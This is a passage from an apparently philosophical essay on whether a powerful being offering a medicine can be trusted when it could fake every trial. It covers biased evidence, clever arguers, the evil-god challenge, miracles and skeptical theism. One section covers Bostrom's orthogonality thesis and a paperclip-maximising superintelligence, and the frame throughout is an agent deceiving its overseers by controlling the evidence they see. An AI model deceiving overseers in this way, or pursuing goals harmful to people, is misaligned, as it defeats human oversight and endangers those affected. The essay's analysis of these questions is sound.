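| 13 | over 99.9% | 90.0% | 51.9% |

If one identity parade in 100 is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the chance of guilt to 95%, and each extra witness after the third weakens the case. In a fair parade, ten witnesses would hardly ever all pick the suspect, even a guilty one, because each has only a 52% chance of picking a guilty suspect. In a biased parade, all ten would pick the suspect about a third of the time. So if all ten agree, the parade was probably biased.

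Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an old rule of Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, which had 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, had to acquit a defendant if all the judges voted to convict. In their model, this rule substantially reduces false convictions. They admit that the exact figures are unlikely to be right because the judges would have talked to each other.

In the table, the chance of guilt falls back towards 50% but never below it, because a biased parade is as likely to have a guilty suspect as an innocent one. If four-fifths of biased parades had innocent suspects, the chance of guilt would fall towards 20%. The doctors' case is more like this second example, because an ill-meaning being has more reason to rig a trial than a well-meaning one. A perfect result can therefore leave the doctors trusting the being less than they did at the start.

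Accounts that agree can also be stronger evidence together than they are separately. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), a paper on legal proof, gives the example of two independent witnesses who tell the same unusual story in a defendant's favour. One such story might sound invented, but two liars who had never spoken would be unlikely to invent the same one, so each witness makes the other more believable. Their agreement is weaker evidence if something other than the truth could have produced it. Police can investigate whether two witnesses have met, but doctors can never rule out a common source if one being can control every scan and every patient's report.

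### True statements chosen by someone else

A person can also mislead without forging anything, by choosing which facts to mention. In *The Bottom Line*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI, imagines two boxes with different owners, one of which contains a diamond. A *curious inquirer* examines the signs on the boxes and then writes down a conclusion. A *clever arguer* takes money from the owner who bids more, writes down that this owner's box has the diamond, and then looks for supporting signs. Only the inquirer's conclusion depends on what is in the boxes, because the arguer chose his based on who paid.

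The signs the arguer points out may still be real. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007), Yudkowsky asks how a listener should treat them if the law forbids the arguer to say anything false. His example is a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely beforehand. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky says the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, depending on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

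Some calculations support his point. If the speaker had decided in advance to report those three flips however they landed, the chance that the coin favors heads is 89%. If the speaker always reports every head, then the other seven flips were tails, and the chance is 6%. If the speaker wants you to believe the coin favors heads, and reports three heads picked at random whenever there are at least three, the chance is about 59%. The listener has to take into account both the fact and the speaker's decision to mention it.

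A weak case from a motivated speaker can therefore count against the speaker's claim. Suppose the speaker who wants you to believe the coin favours heads can mention only one head. You should infer that the other nine flips were tails, which makes the coin 256 times as likely to favour tails as heads. A true fact in favour of heads should then leave you nearly certain that the coin favours tails. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief*, by the essayist Gwern, uses this effect to defend people who become more confident after hearing an argument against their view. If they assume they have heard their opponents' best argument, and it is worse than they expected, their increased confidence may be reasonable.

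A clever arguer's case usually contains some information. dkl9 points out in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (2023) that an arguer with ordinary resources cannot make a convincing case for many false claims. In the notation used for the medicine, *f* is then lower than *g*, so a convincing case should raise the listener's confidence a little. This difference disappears as the arguer gets better, because a good enough arguer can make a convincing case for anything.

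Courts deal with selection by also hearing an arguer with the opposite motive. Yudkowsky thinks this is almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are only two boxes, but he warns that real questions often have many sides. The method also requires opponents of similar ability, and the doctors have nobody who could argue against the being on equal terms.

The coin calculations were easy because they assumed a known rule for choosing what to report. A listener seldom knows the rule, and may be unable to imagine the one a much cleverer speaker is using. Demski's *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* presents a mathematical difficulty for the Bayesian treatment itself, which he links to the problem of logical uncertainty.

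### When to ignore a good argument

A friend of the blogger Scott Alexander complained that he couldn't hire people with the basic skill of accepting a conclusion once they had heard a valid argument for it. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), Alexander says he agreed at first but later decided that accepting arguments this way would be a terrible idea. He expected that he could easily out-argue the average uneducated person, and someone who accepted every argument they couldn't answer would end up believing whatever the best arguer wanted. The title adapts "learned helplessness", the psychologists' term for giving up after repeated failure, to mean no longer treating an argument's persuasiveness as a reason to believe it.

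Suppose a woman with no training in ancient history reads ten books, each giving a different date for the fall of the same city, and finds each one convincing as she reads it. At most one can be right, so she has been convinced by at least nine wrong arguments. Finding the next book convincing should therefore hardly change her mind.

How much a convincing case should change her belief depends on how well she spots bad arguments. Suppose she is convinced by 90% of cases for true theories and 80% of cases for false ones. A convincing case for a theory she thought 1% likely should then raise her estimate only to 1.1%. A historian who is also convinced by 90% of cases for true theories, but by only 5% of cases for false ones, should go from 1% to about 15% after reading the same book. The woman is right to say that she can't answer the argument and still doesn't believe it, but the historian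 should look into it. Everyone is in the woman's position when judging an argument made by an all-powerful being.

Someone who ignores arguments will miss some that are true. A person who never believed anyone with a motive to lie would be very hard to swindle, but would also disregard an honest salesman's warning about a faulty boiler. A listener loses little by ignoring arguments if she can barely tell good ones from bad, but she loses a lot if she could have judged them herself.

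The policy is also easy to abuse. Yudkowsky warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss any evidence you dislike. Someone who already knows the best arguments for their own side has no reason to think an opponent is hiding better ones, so the opponent's facts should count in full. In a comment on his earlier essay, he adds that a person paid to argue would find it useful to accuse the other side of only arguing cleverly.

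A listener can reasonably ignore how persuasive an argument is if the speaker would have made it whether or not it was true, and if she would have found it convincing either way. She can still check any facts in it that are checkable. If a caller gives her a flawless argument for moving her savings today, she can refuse to be persuaded and call her bank. This would not protect her from the being with the medicine, which could intercept the call and pose as the bank.

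## If only prior trust counts, what could justify it?

The doctors have started nearly every calculation so far at 70%, and nobody has defended that figure. If the trial can't change it, the decision about the medicine depends on whether 70% was reasonable. The doctors can't base the figure on their experience of the being, because the being could have staged all of it. But perhaps someone could show by reasoning alone that a very powerful being must be good, or probably is. Most of the philosophers who have tried this were writing about God.

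### Descartes and the circle

In the *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes recalls his old belief that an all-powerful God made him. He asks how he knows that this God hasn't given him experiences of an earth and a sky that don't exist, or even made him go wrong every time he adds two and three. The being with the medicine needs to control only the evidence, but the God Descartes imagines also controls the mind that weighs it.

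Descartes answers that he has an idea of an infinite and perfect being, and that only such a being could have caused that idea, so the being exists. He then argues that a perfect being would not deceive him, because wanting to deceive shows malice or weakness, even if being able to deceive seems to show skill or power. He concludes that he can rely on whatever he perceives clearly.

The theologian Antoine Arnauld, whose objections Descartes published with the book, pointed out that this looks circular. Descartes knows that God exists because he clearly perceives that the proof is sound, but he can trust clear perception only if he already knows that God exists and does not deceive. Descartes replied that he needs God's guarantee only later, when he merely remembers having proved something, because he cannot doubt a proof while he is attending to it.

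The reply doesn't remove the difficulty. A God who could make Descartes get two plus three wrong could also make him feel certain of a bad proof while he was attending to it. The feeling of certainty is then as likely if a deceiver made him as if an honest God did, so he can't use it to work out which of them made him.

The doctors avoid this circle as long as the being leaves their minds alone. They still couldn't use the proof, because it is about a perfect being and they know only that theirs is powerful. Power removes some motives for deceit. A man who could have any amount of money he wanted would not need to hide the faults in a car he was selling. But a powerful being could still be cruel, and a cruel being might deceive people because it enjoyed doing so.

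### A being that doesn't care

Descartes was choosing between a good God and a deceiver. In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), the character Philo lists four possibilities for whatever caused the universe: it is perfectly good, perfectly malicious, both good and malicious, or neither. Philo argues that a world with both happiness and misery cannot prove that its cause was purely good or purely malicious. He would expect nature to be less regular than it is if good and malicious causes opposed each other. He concludes that the cause is most probably indifferent, and cares no more about good and ill than about heat and cold.

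Philo also argues that prior trust is worth having when it rests on solid grounds. Someone who already had such grounds for believing in a good creator might be surprised by the suffering in the world, but could keep the belief, knowing how little people understand. But Philo thinks that everyone in fact has to work out the creator's character from the world itself, and that no one could conclude from the world that its creator is perfectly good.

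His argument against a mixture of goodness and malice works better against two rival gods than against one god with a mixed character. A landlord can keep regular habits all his life while being generous to his family and ruthless to his tenants. Likewise, the being might want to cure one country's patients and poison another's.

Paul Draper, in *Pain and Pleasure* (1989), defines the *hypothesis of indifference* as the claim that neither the nature nor the condition of sentient beings on Earth results from benevolent or malevolent actions by nonhuman persons. This could be true if there is no creator, or if there is one with other interests. He notes that pain and pleasure tend to help animals survive and reproduce: hunger hurts, and eating is pleasant. If nobody designed them for our good or our harm, we would expect them to do this, just as lungs do. A good God would also care how pain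 feels to the animal, and so would have moral reasons to arrange things differently. Draper concludes that the pattern we observe is much more probable if the hypothesis of indifference is true than if God exists. He allows that believers may have other evidence that outweighs it.

Adding indifference to the list of possible intentions can greatly reduce trust. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 35% chance that the being means well, a 5% chance that it means harm, and a 60% chance that it doesn't care. She thinks it is seven times as likely to mean well as to mean harm, but also that it probably doesn't mean well.

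When a being doesn't care about the patients, its trial results are ordinary evidence if it also has no interest in whether the hospitals accept the medicine. But if it wants many people to experiment on, it has as much reason to fake the results as a poisoner would.

*Who Knows!* (Gel, 2025) sets aside an indifferent God, arguing that it would create nothing, or would create with no interest in mind. That may be true of a God indifferent to everything, but a God who cared about stars and not about people would have a reason to make a universe, and people might appear in it as a side effect.

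### A mirror image for every defence

Most people who believe in God never seriously consider that he might be evil. *The evil-god challenge* (Law, 2010) asks them to explain why belief in an all-powerful, all-knowing and all-good God is significantly more reasonable than belief in one who is just as powerful and knowing but wholly evil. Edward Madden and Peter Hare discussed the idea in 1968, Stephen Cahn did so in the 1970s, and Peter Millican made much the same argument in 1989.

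Believers usually say that there is too much good in the world for an evil God to have made it. Law asks why the amount of evil doesn't rule out a good God in the same way. Believers have long had answers to that, but someone defending an evil God could adapt them:

| Why would a good God allow evil? | Why would an evil God allow good? |
|---|---|
| Freedom lets people choose to do good, though some choose evil | Freedom lets people choose to do evil, though some choose good |
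| Some goods need evils: nobody can forgive without having been wronged | Some evils need goods: nobody can envy unless someone else is better off |
| Hardship can make people brave and patient | Comfort can make people lazy and selfish |
| God will make it up to those who suffer after they die | God will make the happy pay for it after they die |

Law does not believe in an evil God. He expects people to find the answers on the right absurd, and he wants to know why they take those on the left seriously.

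Page and Baker-Hytch (2020), in *Meeting the evil god challenge*, divide the supposed symmetry between a good God and an evil God into three claims. The first is that the two ideas are about equally coherent and plausible in themselves. The second is that the evidence for a creator supports both about equally. The third is that explanations of why an evil God would allow good work about as well as explanations of why a good God would allow evil. If all three claims are true, and an evil God is very improbable, then so is a good one. To answer the challenge, a believer has to show that at least one of the claims is false.

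The doctors can't conclude that neither kind of being exists, because a being of one kind or the other has just handed over a medicine. Page and Baker-Hytch describe a believer in a similar position, who has strong evidence for some sort of God but finds that the good and evil in the world balance each other as evidence of God's character. If a good God and an evil God were the only possibilities and everything else was also equal, the believer's trust that God is good would be 50%.

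Law relies on mimicry to argue that miracles and religious experiences do not favour a good God. In a passage that Gel quotes, he says an evil God "will have no difficulty duping human beings" into thinking it good. The ordinary good in the world is harder to dismiss as a trick. An evil God can fake a miracle without giving up anything it wants, but it can't give a child a happy year without allowing some happiness. It might still do so to cause worse suffering later. Hendricks (2018), in *Sceptical theism and the evil-god challenge*, argues that the good in the world doesn't count against an evil God, because doubts about our ability to guess God's reasons apply to an evil God too.

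### Could anything be wholly evil?

Some philosophers reply that a wholly evil God is impossible. According to the *privation theory*, which goes back to Augustine, evil is the lack of something that ought to be present. Blindness is bad for human beings because they ought to be able to see, but having no wings isn't bad for them. If evil is only a lack, nothing can be wholly evil, including a God who is the source of everything else.

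Page and Baker-Hytch support this theory by looking at how people use the word "good". Good books, good husbands and good assassins share no single quality, but each does what a thing of its kind is supposed to do, and a bad one fails to. If badness is always a failure to meet a standard, then it depends on goodness, and they see no equally natural way to explain goodness in terms of badness.

Law disagreed in comments reproduced on Strange Notions, a website for debate between Catholics and atheists. He said that many evils do not look like mere lacks and that some goods do, such as peace, which is more naturally understood as the absence of something bad. *On the Privation Theory of Evil* notes that pain is a common counterexample. A toothache seems to be more than a lack of comfort, since a numb tooth also lacks comfort but doesn't hurt.

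In *The evil-god challenge: extended and defended*, Collins (2019) argues that a believer in an evil God could adopt a mirror image of the privation theory of evil, in which good is only a lack of evil. Collins (2024) returns to whether the best arguments for the original theory support the reversed version equally well in *The privation theory of evil and the evil-God challenge*, and tentatively answers that they mostly do, though not perfectly. But *El desafío del dios malvado*, a Spanish article on the challenge, quotes him as calling the whole project probably quixotic because there are so many arguments for a supremely good God.

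Even if the privation theory is true, it does little to help the doctors. Human poisoners exist, whatever evil turns out to be, and none of them has to be entirely evil. The example of the assassin is also worrying. A healthy tiger is a good tiger, and it is dangerous to people because it is good at what tigers do. The being could be good in that sense and still not be good to its patients.

Page and Baker-Hytch mention other theories that would rule out an evil God. For instance, if God's will or character sets the standard of goodness, no God can count as evil. But a God who enjoyed torture would then count as good, and people would have just as much reason to fear it. Symes proposes in *Defeating the Evil God Challenge* (2024) that it is more reasonable to include goodness in the concept of god than to include evil. This raises a similar worry, because the proposal could be right about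 the word "god" while the doctors remain unsure whether the word applies to this being.

Page and Baker-Hytch argue that the theories ruling out an evil God have a fair chance of being true, and that this makes an evil God less probable. They do not claim to have proved that one is impossible. Someone might start out considering a good and an evil God equally likely, then come to give a 60% chance that one of these theories is true. If nothing else changes, the probability of an evil God falls to 40% of what it was. A good God is then two and a half times as likely as an evil one, so if one of the two exists, the chance that it is the good one is about 71%.

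### Does perfect knowledge bring goodness?

Richard Swinburne argues that God will do what is good because God is all-knowing and perfectly free. An all-knowing being knows which actions are good, and anyone who recognises that an action is good has a reason to do it. A perfectly free being has no irrational desires that could stop it from acting on its reasons.

Moral truths have to exist for such a being to know, and knowing them has to be enough to motivate it. Page and Baker-Hytch connect arguments of this kind with *moral motivation internalism*, the view that nobody can want something, all things considered, without believing it is good. On this view, a being whose beliefs about what is good were always true would never want anything bad.

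Spite seems to be a counterexample. A man may burn his brother's letters because he knows it is wrong. Defenders of internalism can say that he thinks revenge is good in some way, or that anger has overcome his judgement. An all-knowing and perfectly free being couldn't fail in either way. But Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he is right, a being could know every moral truth and not care about any of them.

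The doctors would also have to know that their being is all-knowing and perfectly free. A being that can forge every scan in the country must know a great deal about scans, but it might know nothing about ethics.

### What an evil God would be likely to do

Other replies to Law use evidence. If an evil God would be less likely than a good one to make a world like ours, then the world is evidence of a good God. According to Gel, Rad Miksa argued in 2022 that an evil God would be so possessive and unwilling to share that it would most likely create nothing. Page and Baker-Hytch argue similarly that a being consumed by hatred might hate even itself and prefer to be miserable alone. A good God, they think, would want other conscious beings to exist so that it could love them.

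Page and Baker-Hytch compare this to finding dinner cooked and wondering whether Derek or Laura made it. If the dish contains meat that took a lot of preparation, and Laura hates preparing meat, Derek probably made it. This inference depends on knowing what Laura is like, but as they themselves remark, nobody has given a substantial account of an evil God's psychology. Suppose a good God would create conscious beings with probability 0.9 and a possessive evil God with probability 0.3. Someone who started at even odds should then be 75% confident that the creator is good. But a sadistic God would need victims. If it too would create conscious beings with probability 0.9, their existence would be no evidence of which God made them.

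Page and Baker-Hytch have a better argument about what kind of world an evil God would make. They imagine a torture world, where people have no freedom, are in constant pain, and have to watch their families suffer the same. Everyone they asked would much rather live in a mixed world, where people are free and things often go badly. An evil God who wanted as much evil as possible should therefore have made the torture world. A good God has less reason to replace the mixed world with one of pure bliss and no freedom, because many people would prefer a life in which their choices matter, or would at least hesitate to choose the bliss. They conclude that our world is stronger evidence against an evil God than against a good one.

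This does seem to break the symmetry, at least if the evil God wants the worst possible world and isn't saving it for later. But a good God had alternatives to our world besides pure bliss, such as a world with the same freedom and no childhood cancer, which most people would presumably prefer to ours. The argument is also little help in judging agents with smaller ambitions. The being with the medicine may want to kill one country's population without wanting anyone to suffer for as long as possible.

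Page and Baker-Hytch would object that a nearly evil God is a less simple hypothesis than a perfectly evil one. Gel reports a related argument by Calum Miller that having a property without limit is simpler than having a finite amount of it. But every agent we know of has a mixed character, so simplicity is a poor reason to prefer extremes when judging one powerful being within the universe, though it may be a good one when explaining why there is a universe.

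### If an evil God made our minds

Gel's reply to the challenge takes up Descartes's worry about deception. He proposes an *Anti-Skepticism Principle*, under which we should, all else being equal, prefer the hypothesis that does less to lead us into radical scepticism. If two theories explained things equally well, but one made it 95% likely that our minds were radically unreliable and the other made it only 5% likely, we should choose the second.

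Gel gives an example from physics. In 1896 Ludwig Boltzmann proposed that the universe we observe is a random fluctuation in a much larger, dead one. Physicists later realised that in such a universe most observers would probably be isolated brains that had formed by chance and were hallucinating their surroundings. Anyone who accepted the theory would have reason to doubt the observations that supported it. Gel says physicists considered this sufficient reason to abandon the theory.

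Gel argues that an evil God would enjoy deceiving people. It might let a man believe for years that he has a loving family, then reveal that they never existed, torture him, wipe his memory and start again. A good God would value truth, beauty and love, and people need fairly reliable minds to pursue any of these. Gel concludes that if everything else is equal, as Law claims, we should prefer the good God.

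Collins had already objected that an evil God also needs people to see the world fairly accurately, because someone who is only dreaming can't harm anyone. Gel answers that an evil God could let people be right about those they hate and wrong about those they love, or could deceive only some people. He also accepts, for the sake of argument, that a good God might have a hidden reason to deceive us, but says a good God would do so only as a last resort, whereas an evil God would need a strong reason not to.

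Gel's argument could be about evidence or about which beliefs we can live with. If we treat the reliability of our minds as a known fact and apply his figures of 95% and 5% to the good and evil Gods, that fact is 19 times as likely if a good God made us. This would raise the probability of a good God from 50% to 95%. But Smith also takes his mind's reliability for granted during his illusory years, so he could do the same calculation and become 95% confident that a good God made him. Our minds do seem reliable, but an evil God could have made them seem so.

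Gel also suggests that we could treat reliable minds as a requirement of rational thought, and prefer the good God for that reason. It is hard to see how anyone could reason while assuming their reasoning was worthless. That makes the evil God hypothesis unusable, but it could still be true. The doctors can doubt the scans without doubting their own minds, so the Anti-Skepticism Principle gives them no reason to trust the being.

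Scrutton (2016), in *Why not believe in an evil God?*, also appeals to practical considerations, using *pragmatic encroachment*, the theory that the stakes can affect whether a belief is justified. In the doctors' case, this theory would probably make trust harder to justify. A doctor who wrongly trusts the medicine may poison everybody in the country, which is worse than leaving her patients with cancer by wrongly distrusting it. She therefore needs better grounds for calling the medicine safe than she would for calling a cough sweet safe.

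### Intelligence and goals

A similar dispute concerns artificial minds. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. His best-known example is a superintelligent machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It would feel no malice towards people, but would turn them and all other available resources into paperclips.

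In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) argues that a superintelligence is more likely to be ethical than Bostrom allows. Even "make paperclips" is too vague to program, because it leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. Nobody could settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was. Petersen thinks it would do this by looking for a set of beliefs and aims that fit together.

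He then argues that a coherent agent has to treat its future self as carrying on its aims. For software that can copy and rewrite itself, there is no sharp difference between its future self and a successor, or between its past self and the people who designed it. The machine would therefore treat its designers' aims as relevant to its own, and would realise that they wanted paperclips for holding paper. The designers' aims are connected with other people's in the same way. Petersen suggests that ethical reasoning may just be forming one's own goals by making everybody's goals cohere.

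The argument is weakest where it moves from understanding the designers' aims to sharing them. A daughter may know why her parents wanted her to be a lawyer and still prefer to build boats. Petersen also mentions Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. Petersen accepts that his argument would not apply to a machine whose goal was simple enough to specify exactly, such as making copies of one precisely described object. Overall, he gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical.

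Bostrom's thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it doesn't justify a particular level of distrust. Possible outcomes can differ greatly in likelihood. A typist could type any string of letters, for example, but most of what typists type makes sense. How likely a machine is to have harmful goals depends on how it acquired its goals.

### How confident could the doctors be?

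If none of these arguments is convincing, we could divide the probability equally among the possibilities, but the result would depend on how we list them. If the being is either well-meaning or ill-meaning, equal shares give it a 50% chance of meaning well. Adding indifference reduces this to 33%, and Hume's list of four reduces it to 25%, even though the doctors have learned nothing new about the being.

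A partly convincing argument can raise trust, but by less than one might hope. Suppose a doctor's trust in the being starts at 50%, and she considers Swinburne's argument. She gives an 80% chance that there are moral truths and that the being knows them. If so, she gives a 50% chance that knowing them would motivate it, and if it would, a 70% chance that no other desire would get in the way. The whole argument therefore has a 28% chance of working. If it fails, her trust stays at 50%, so her overall trust should be 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.5, or 64%. A colleague who started at 10% and agreed with her about the argument would reach only 35%.

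To get from 50% to 95% in this way, a doctor would have to be 90% sure that the argument was sound and that it applied to this being. None of the arguments here justifies that much confidence. Several give good reason to think a wholly evil God less likely than a wholly good one. But the doctors are also worried about beings that are merely callous, or cruel to some people and kind to others, and the arguments establish very little about those.

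## Can the agent's own word or past conduct establish that it means well?

The doctors could ask this being about itself instead of arguing about what powerful beings are like in general. It tells them that it means well and that it has already cured thousands of people in a neighbouring country. The hospitals there confirm the cures. People usually decide whether to trust a stranger on this kind of evidence.

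Religious believers have disputed for centuries whether an agent's word or past conduct is good evidence that it means well. Anyone who relies on a revelation has to know both that it came from God and that what God says is true. Proof of the first does not establish the second, just as a royal seal may prove that a king sent a letter without proving that the letter is true.

### Signs from a false prophet

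In Deuteronomy 13, Moses warns the Israelites about a prophet who promises a sign or wonder, sees it come true, and then urges people to worship other gods. Moses tells them not to listen to the prophet, because God is testing whether they love God. In Deuteronomy 18, he adds that if a prediction made in God's name fails, it did not come from God. A successful prediction is therefore not enough to show that a prophet can be trusted, though a failed one counts against him.

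The Mu'tazilites, a school of medieval Muslim theologians who relied heavily on reason, held that right and wrong are objective and that people can work out that God does no wrong. They argued that a just God would not perform a miracle for a liar, so a miracle shows that a prophet is truthful. The argument works only for people who already know that God is just. They can't learn this from the prophet, because they have no reason yet to believe him.

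*A Miracle for Whom?* (2025) reconstructs an unusual version of this view, by the Shi'i theologian al-Sharif al-Murtada, who died in 1044. He required only that the prophet's immediate audience be unable to perform the miracle, whereas most scholars required that no ordinary human being could ever perform it. He also thought that God's usual patterns could differ from place to place, so snow might count as a miracle in a country that had never had any. Because he required so little of the event, his argument depends almost entirely on God's character. In his account, God has a duty not to break an established pattern without a good moral reason, and vouching for a true prophet is such a reason.

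The Ash'arites, a rival school, could not easily argue this way. Early members held that God's will determines what justice is, so people have no independent standard for predicting that God would refuse to give a liar a miracle. Heer (2006), in *The Proof for the Truthfulness of the Prophet*, describes how later Ash'arites tried to establish revelation by reason in seven steps, from the origin of the universe to the miracles of Muhammad. They thought they could prove every step but one, and admitted that they had no rational proof that a miracle shows a prophet to be truthful.

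They offered an analogy instead. A man stands up in front of a king and his court and announces that he is the king's spokesman. He asks the king to confirm it by doing something he never normally does. If the king then takes off his crown and puts it on the floor, everyone will know the man is telling the truth.

The court would learn that the king had sent him. But if the spokesman then announced that taxes would fall next year, the crown on the floor would show that the king wanted people to believe this, and he might want that even if it were false.

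The Ash'arites themselves found the analogy unconvincing and offered another argument. They believed that God directly causes everything that happens, including all human knowledge. In their account, when people see a miracle and hear the prophet speak, God creates in them the knowledge that the prophet is truthful. They said that God could not create the same knowledge about a liar, because people would then know something false, which is logically impossible.

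They were right in the sense that nobody can know a falsehood. But the witness's conviction is no more reliable than Descartes's feeling of certainty, since God could presumably create a mistaken conviction that felt exactly like knowledge.

### Greater power or better doctrine

Locke's *A Discourse of Miracles*, written in 1701 or 1702, treats a miracle as a messenger's credentials. Locke admits that nobody knows the limits of what good and bad angels can do, so a spectator can rarely be certain that only God could have performed a particular wonder. He thinks the spectator doesn't need to know, because if two messengers contradict each other, God sent the one who shows the greater power. Pharaoh's magicians matched Moses when he produced serpents, blood and frogs. But Moses's serpent ate theirs, and he produced lice, which they could not. A messenger's miracle stands until somebody opposes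 it with a greater one.

This rule could mislead the doctors. Suppose two beings offer rival medicines, and one easily overpowers the other. The doctors have learned only which being is stronger. Locke can conclude more because he already believes that the strongest being of all is God, whose "honour and goodness" would never let an impostor outdo his messenger. If the strongest being meant harm, anyone who followed Locke's rule would always choose the harmful medicine.

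Samuel Clarke, an English clergyman and philosopher of the next generation, relied more on the message. In *Proposition XIV* of his defence of Christianity, he says that people can hardly ever tell from a miracle itself whether God, a good angel or an evil one performed it, so they have to look at the doctrine it is supposed to prove. If the doctrine encourages vice, as in his example of the prophet in Deuteronomy, no miracle can support it, because we are surer of the difference between good and evil than of who performed any miracle. If the doctrine is morally neutral and there are miracles on both sides, people should believe the side that shows greater power. If the doctrine promotes virtue and nobody can show greater miracles against it, people should accept it as coming from God.

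Some critics said Clarke's argument was circular because he used the doctrine to prove the miracles and the miracles to prove the doctrine. He replied that he assumed only that the doctrine was possible and not wicked, and that the miracle then proved it true. That seems a fair answer.

Clarke has more difficulty with an evil spirit that teaches virtue in order to be believed. He thinks evil spirits would not undermine their own kingdom, but a patient one might teach virtue for a century so that people would accept one disastrous instruction at the end. He also argues that God would not allow a deception that wise and honest people could not discover, because that would be the same as deceiving them himself. Clarke says that God evidently stops evil spirits from killing everyone, and must stop them from deceiving everyone for the same reason. But people can see that they are still alive,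 whereas someone perfectly deceived would still think that God was protecting him from deception.

Locke and Clarke both ultimately rely on God's goodness, as the Mu'tazilites did. Clarke's test could still help the doctors if the being told them to force its medicine on prisoners, because they could refuse without looking at any scans. But they would learn very little from kind instructions, since a clever poisoner would give those too.

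### The fawn and the infant

The modern dispute about God's word grew out of an argument about suffering. In 1979 the philosopher William Rowe described a fawn trapped in a forest fire and asked what could justify God in permitting its pain. Philosophers now call an evil *inscrutable* if we have thought about it and can see nothing that would justify God in permitting it, and *gratuitous* if nothing actually would. Rowe argued that the world has so many inscrutable evils that some are probably gratuitous. He concluded that God probably does not exist, because a perfect God would allow no gratuitous evils.

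Stephen Wykstra replied in 1984 that God's wisdom may be to ours roughly as an adult's is to a one-month-old infant's. A baby doesn't know why its mother lets a nurse stick a needle in its arm. Likewise, if God had a reason for letting the fawn burn, we should not expect to see it. This view is called *skeptical theism*. It holds that our failure to see a reason for an evil is not good evidence that God has none. Someone who glances into a garage from the street can rule out an elephant but not insects. Skeptical theists think God's reasons, like the insects, could be there without our seeing them.

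We are about equally likely to see no reason whether or not God has one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The skepticism also applies to good things. According to Law's draft *Wielenberg's Divine Lies, and McBrayer and Swenson's response*, the skeptical theist Michael Bergmann accepts that the order in nature and the joy in people's lives give us no reason to think that a good being caused them. We can then learn nothing about the maker's intentions by inspecting the world, which is close to what the forum skeptic said about an all-powerful being. Bergmann adds that people may have other grounds for believing that God is good. An obvious possibility is that God has told them so.

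### Could a good God lie?

Wielenberg (2010), in *Sceptical theism and divine lies*, argues that if God may have unseen reasons to permit evil, as skeptical theists hold, he may also have unseen reasons to lie. Suppose a Christian believes, solely on God's word, that the faithful will have eternal life. If she can't tell whether God has a good reason to deceive her about this, she doesn't know it is true. Wielenberg offers skeptical theists a choice between giving up knowledge that rests on God's word alone and giving up their answer to Rowe.

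A being that means well might still lie, for example to comfort someone. So even if the doctors trusted its intentions completely, that would not be enough reason to take its word.

Aaron Segal's first objection to Wielenberg, made in 2011, was about logic. On Wielenberg's account, God's word could be safe either because God has no good reason to lie or because he has one but doesn't act on it. Wielenberg argued that we have no grounds for believing either. Segal replied that we can be sure a coin will land heads or tails without having grounds to expect heads or grounds to expect tails. In the same way, we might know that God's word is safe without knowing why.

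Segal's other, more important objection is that people don't need to survey God's possible reasons for lying before they believe him. People generally accept what others tell them, and some philosophers think they are entitled to do so without special evidence. Believers may also have reasons to trust God in particular, such as that his earlier statements turned out to be true, or that he is morally perfect and lying is usually wrong. If believers can know on grounds like these that God is telling the truth, they can infer that he had no overriding reason to lie.

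In 2012, Justin McBrayer and Philip Swenson, who defend skeptical theism, conceded that God might be lying but said that, other things being equal, God would tell us the truth. People sometimes lie too, and it is still reasonable to believe them when we can't tell whether they are.

Law (2014), in *Defence and development of Erik Wielenberg's argument re sceptical theism*, defends Wielenberg against all of these objections. He avoids Segal's logical objection by considering only reasons on which God would be certain to act. This also makes God's perfection part of the problem, because a perfect being would always tell a lie that it ought to tell, while an ordinarily decent man might be too squeamish.

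In Law's main example, a woman called Sally is playing a game of dare. Before she tells you something, she draws a ball from an urn. If the ball is black she lies, and otherwise she tells the truth. You have no idea what proportion of the balls are black. Normally you would believe Sally, but once you know about the urn you can't, because you have no basis for thinking she is unlikely to be lying. It would be silly to reply that people usually tell the truth, that you therefore know what she said is true, and that the ball therefore wasn't black. Law thinks Segal's believer reasons this way. In skeptical theism, God's hidden reasons take the place of the urn.

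Law answers McBrayer and Swenson with the example of John, who would be naked at home, other things being equal, but is nearly always dressed because he lives with people who are easily offended. Similarly, even if we know what God would do, other things being equal, we can't infer how often he has reason to do otherwise. Law adds in the earlier draft that we can trust other people because we know roughly how limited they are and have long experience of them mostly telling the truth. Skeptical theists deny that we understand God's reasons nearly as well.

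A believer could say that an unknown risk of God lying is no reason to stop trusting him, and that only a risk known to be substantial would justify doing so. In a footnote, Law borrows John Beaudoin's reply that Rowe could then say an unknown chance of a hidden reason does not require him to give up his conclusion about the fawn. It seems a skeptical theist could not accept one of these arguments and reject the other.

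Someone who isn't a skeptical theist can reply that great power removes many motives for lying. But this reply involves guessing what God wants and how he could get it, which skeptical theists say we are in no position to do.

Some skeptical theists go further than Wykstra's reply requires, and say that if God exists we should expect to see evils that look pointless. Wielenberg (2015) objects that God would then be deceiving people by arranging a misleading appearance. DePoe (2017), in *Positive skeptical theism and the problem of divine deception*, argues that God is not a deceiver, because God does not intend to make anyone believe anything false and gives no one evidence that would justify a false belief.

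Intention does seem to matter to whether someone is a deceiver. A man who leaves his lights on for the cat hasn't deceived the burglar who concludes that he is at home. DePoe's claim about evidence is more doubtful, since suffering that looks pointless seems to be at least some evidence that it is pointless. He replies that an appearance isn't automatically evidence. But even if he is right about the word "deceiver", the burglar still has a false belief, and doctors misled into poisoning their patients would not care much whether the being had intended to mislead them. DePoe also says little about plain statements. Someone who promises eternal life, knowing that it isn't coming and wanting people to believe the promise, is a deceiver on anyone's definition.

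### A record of deception

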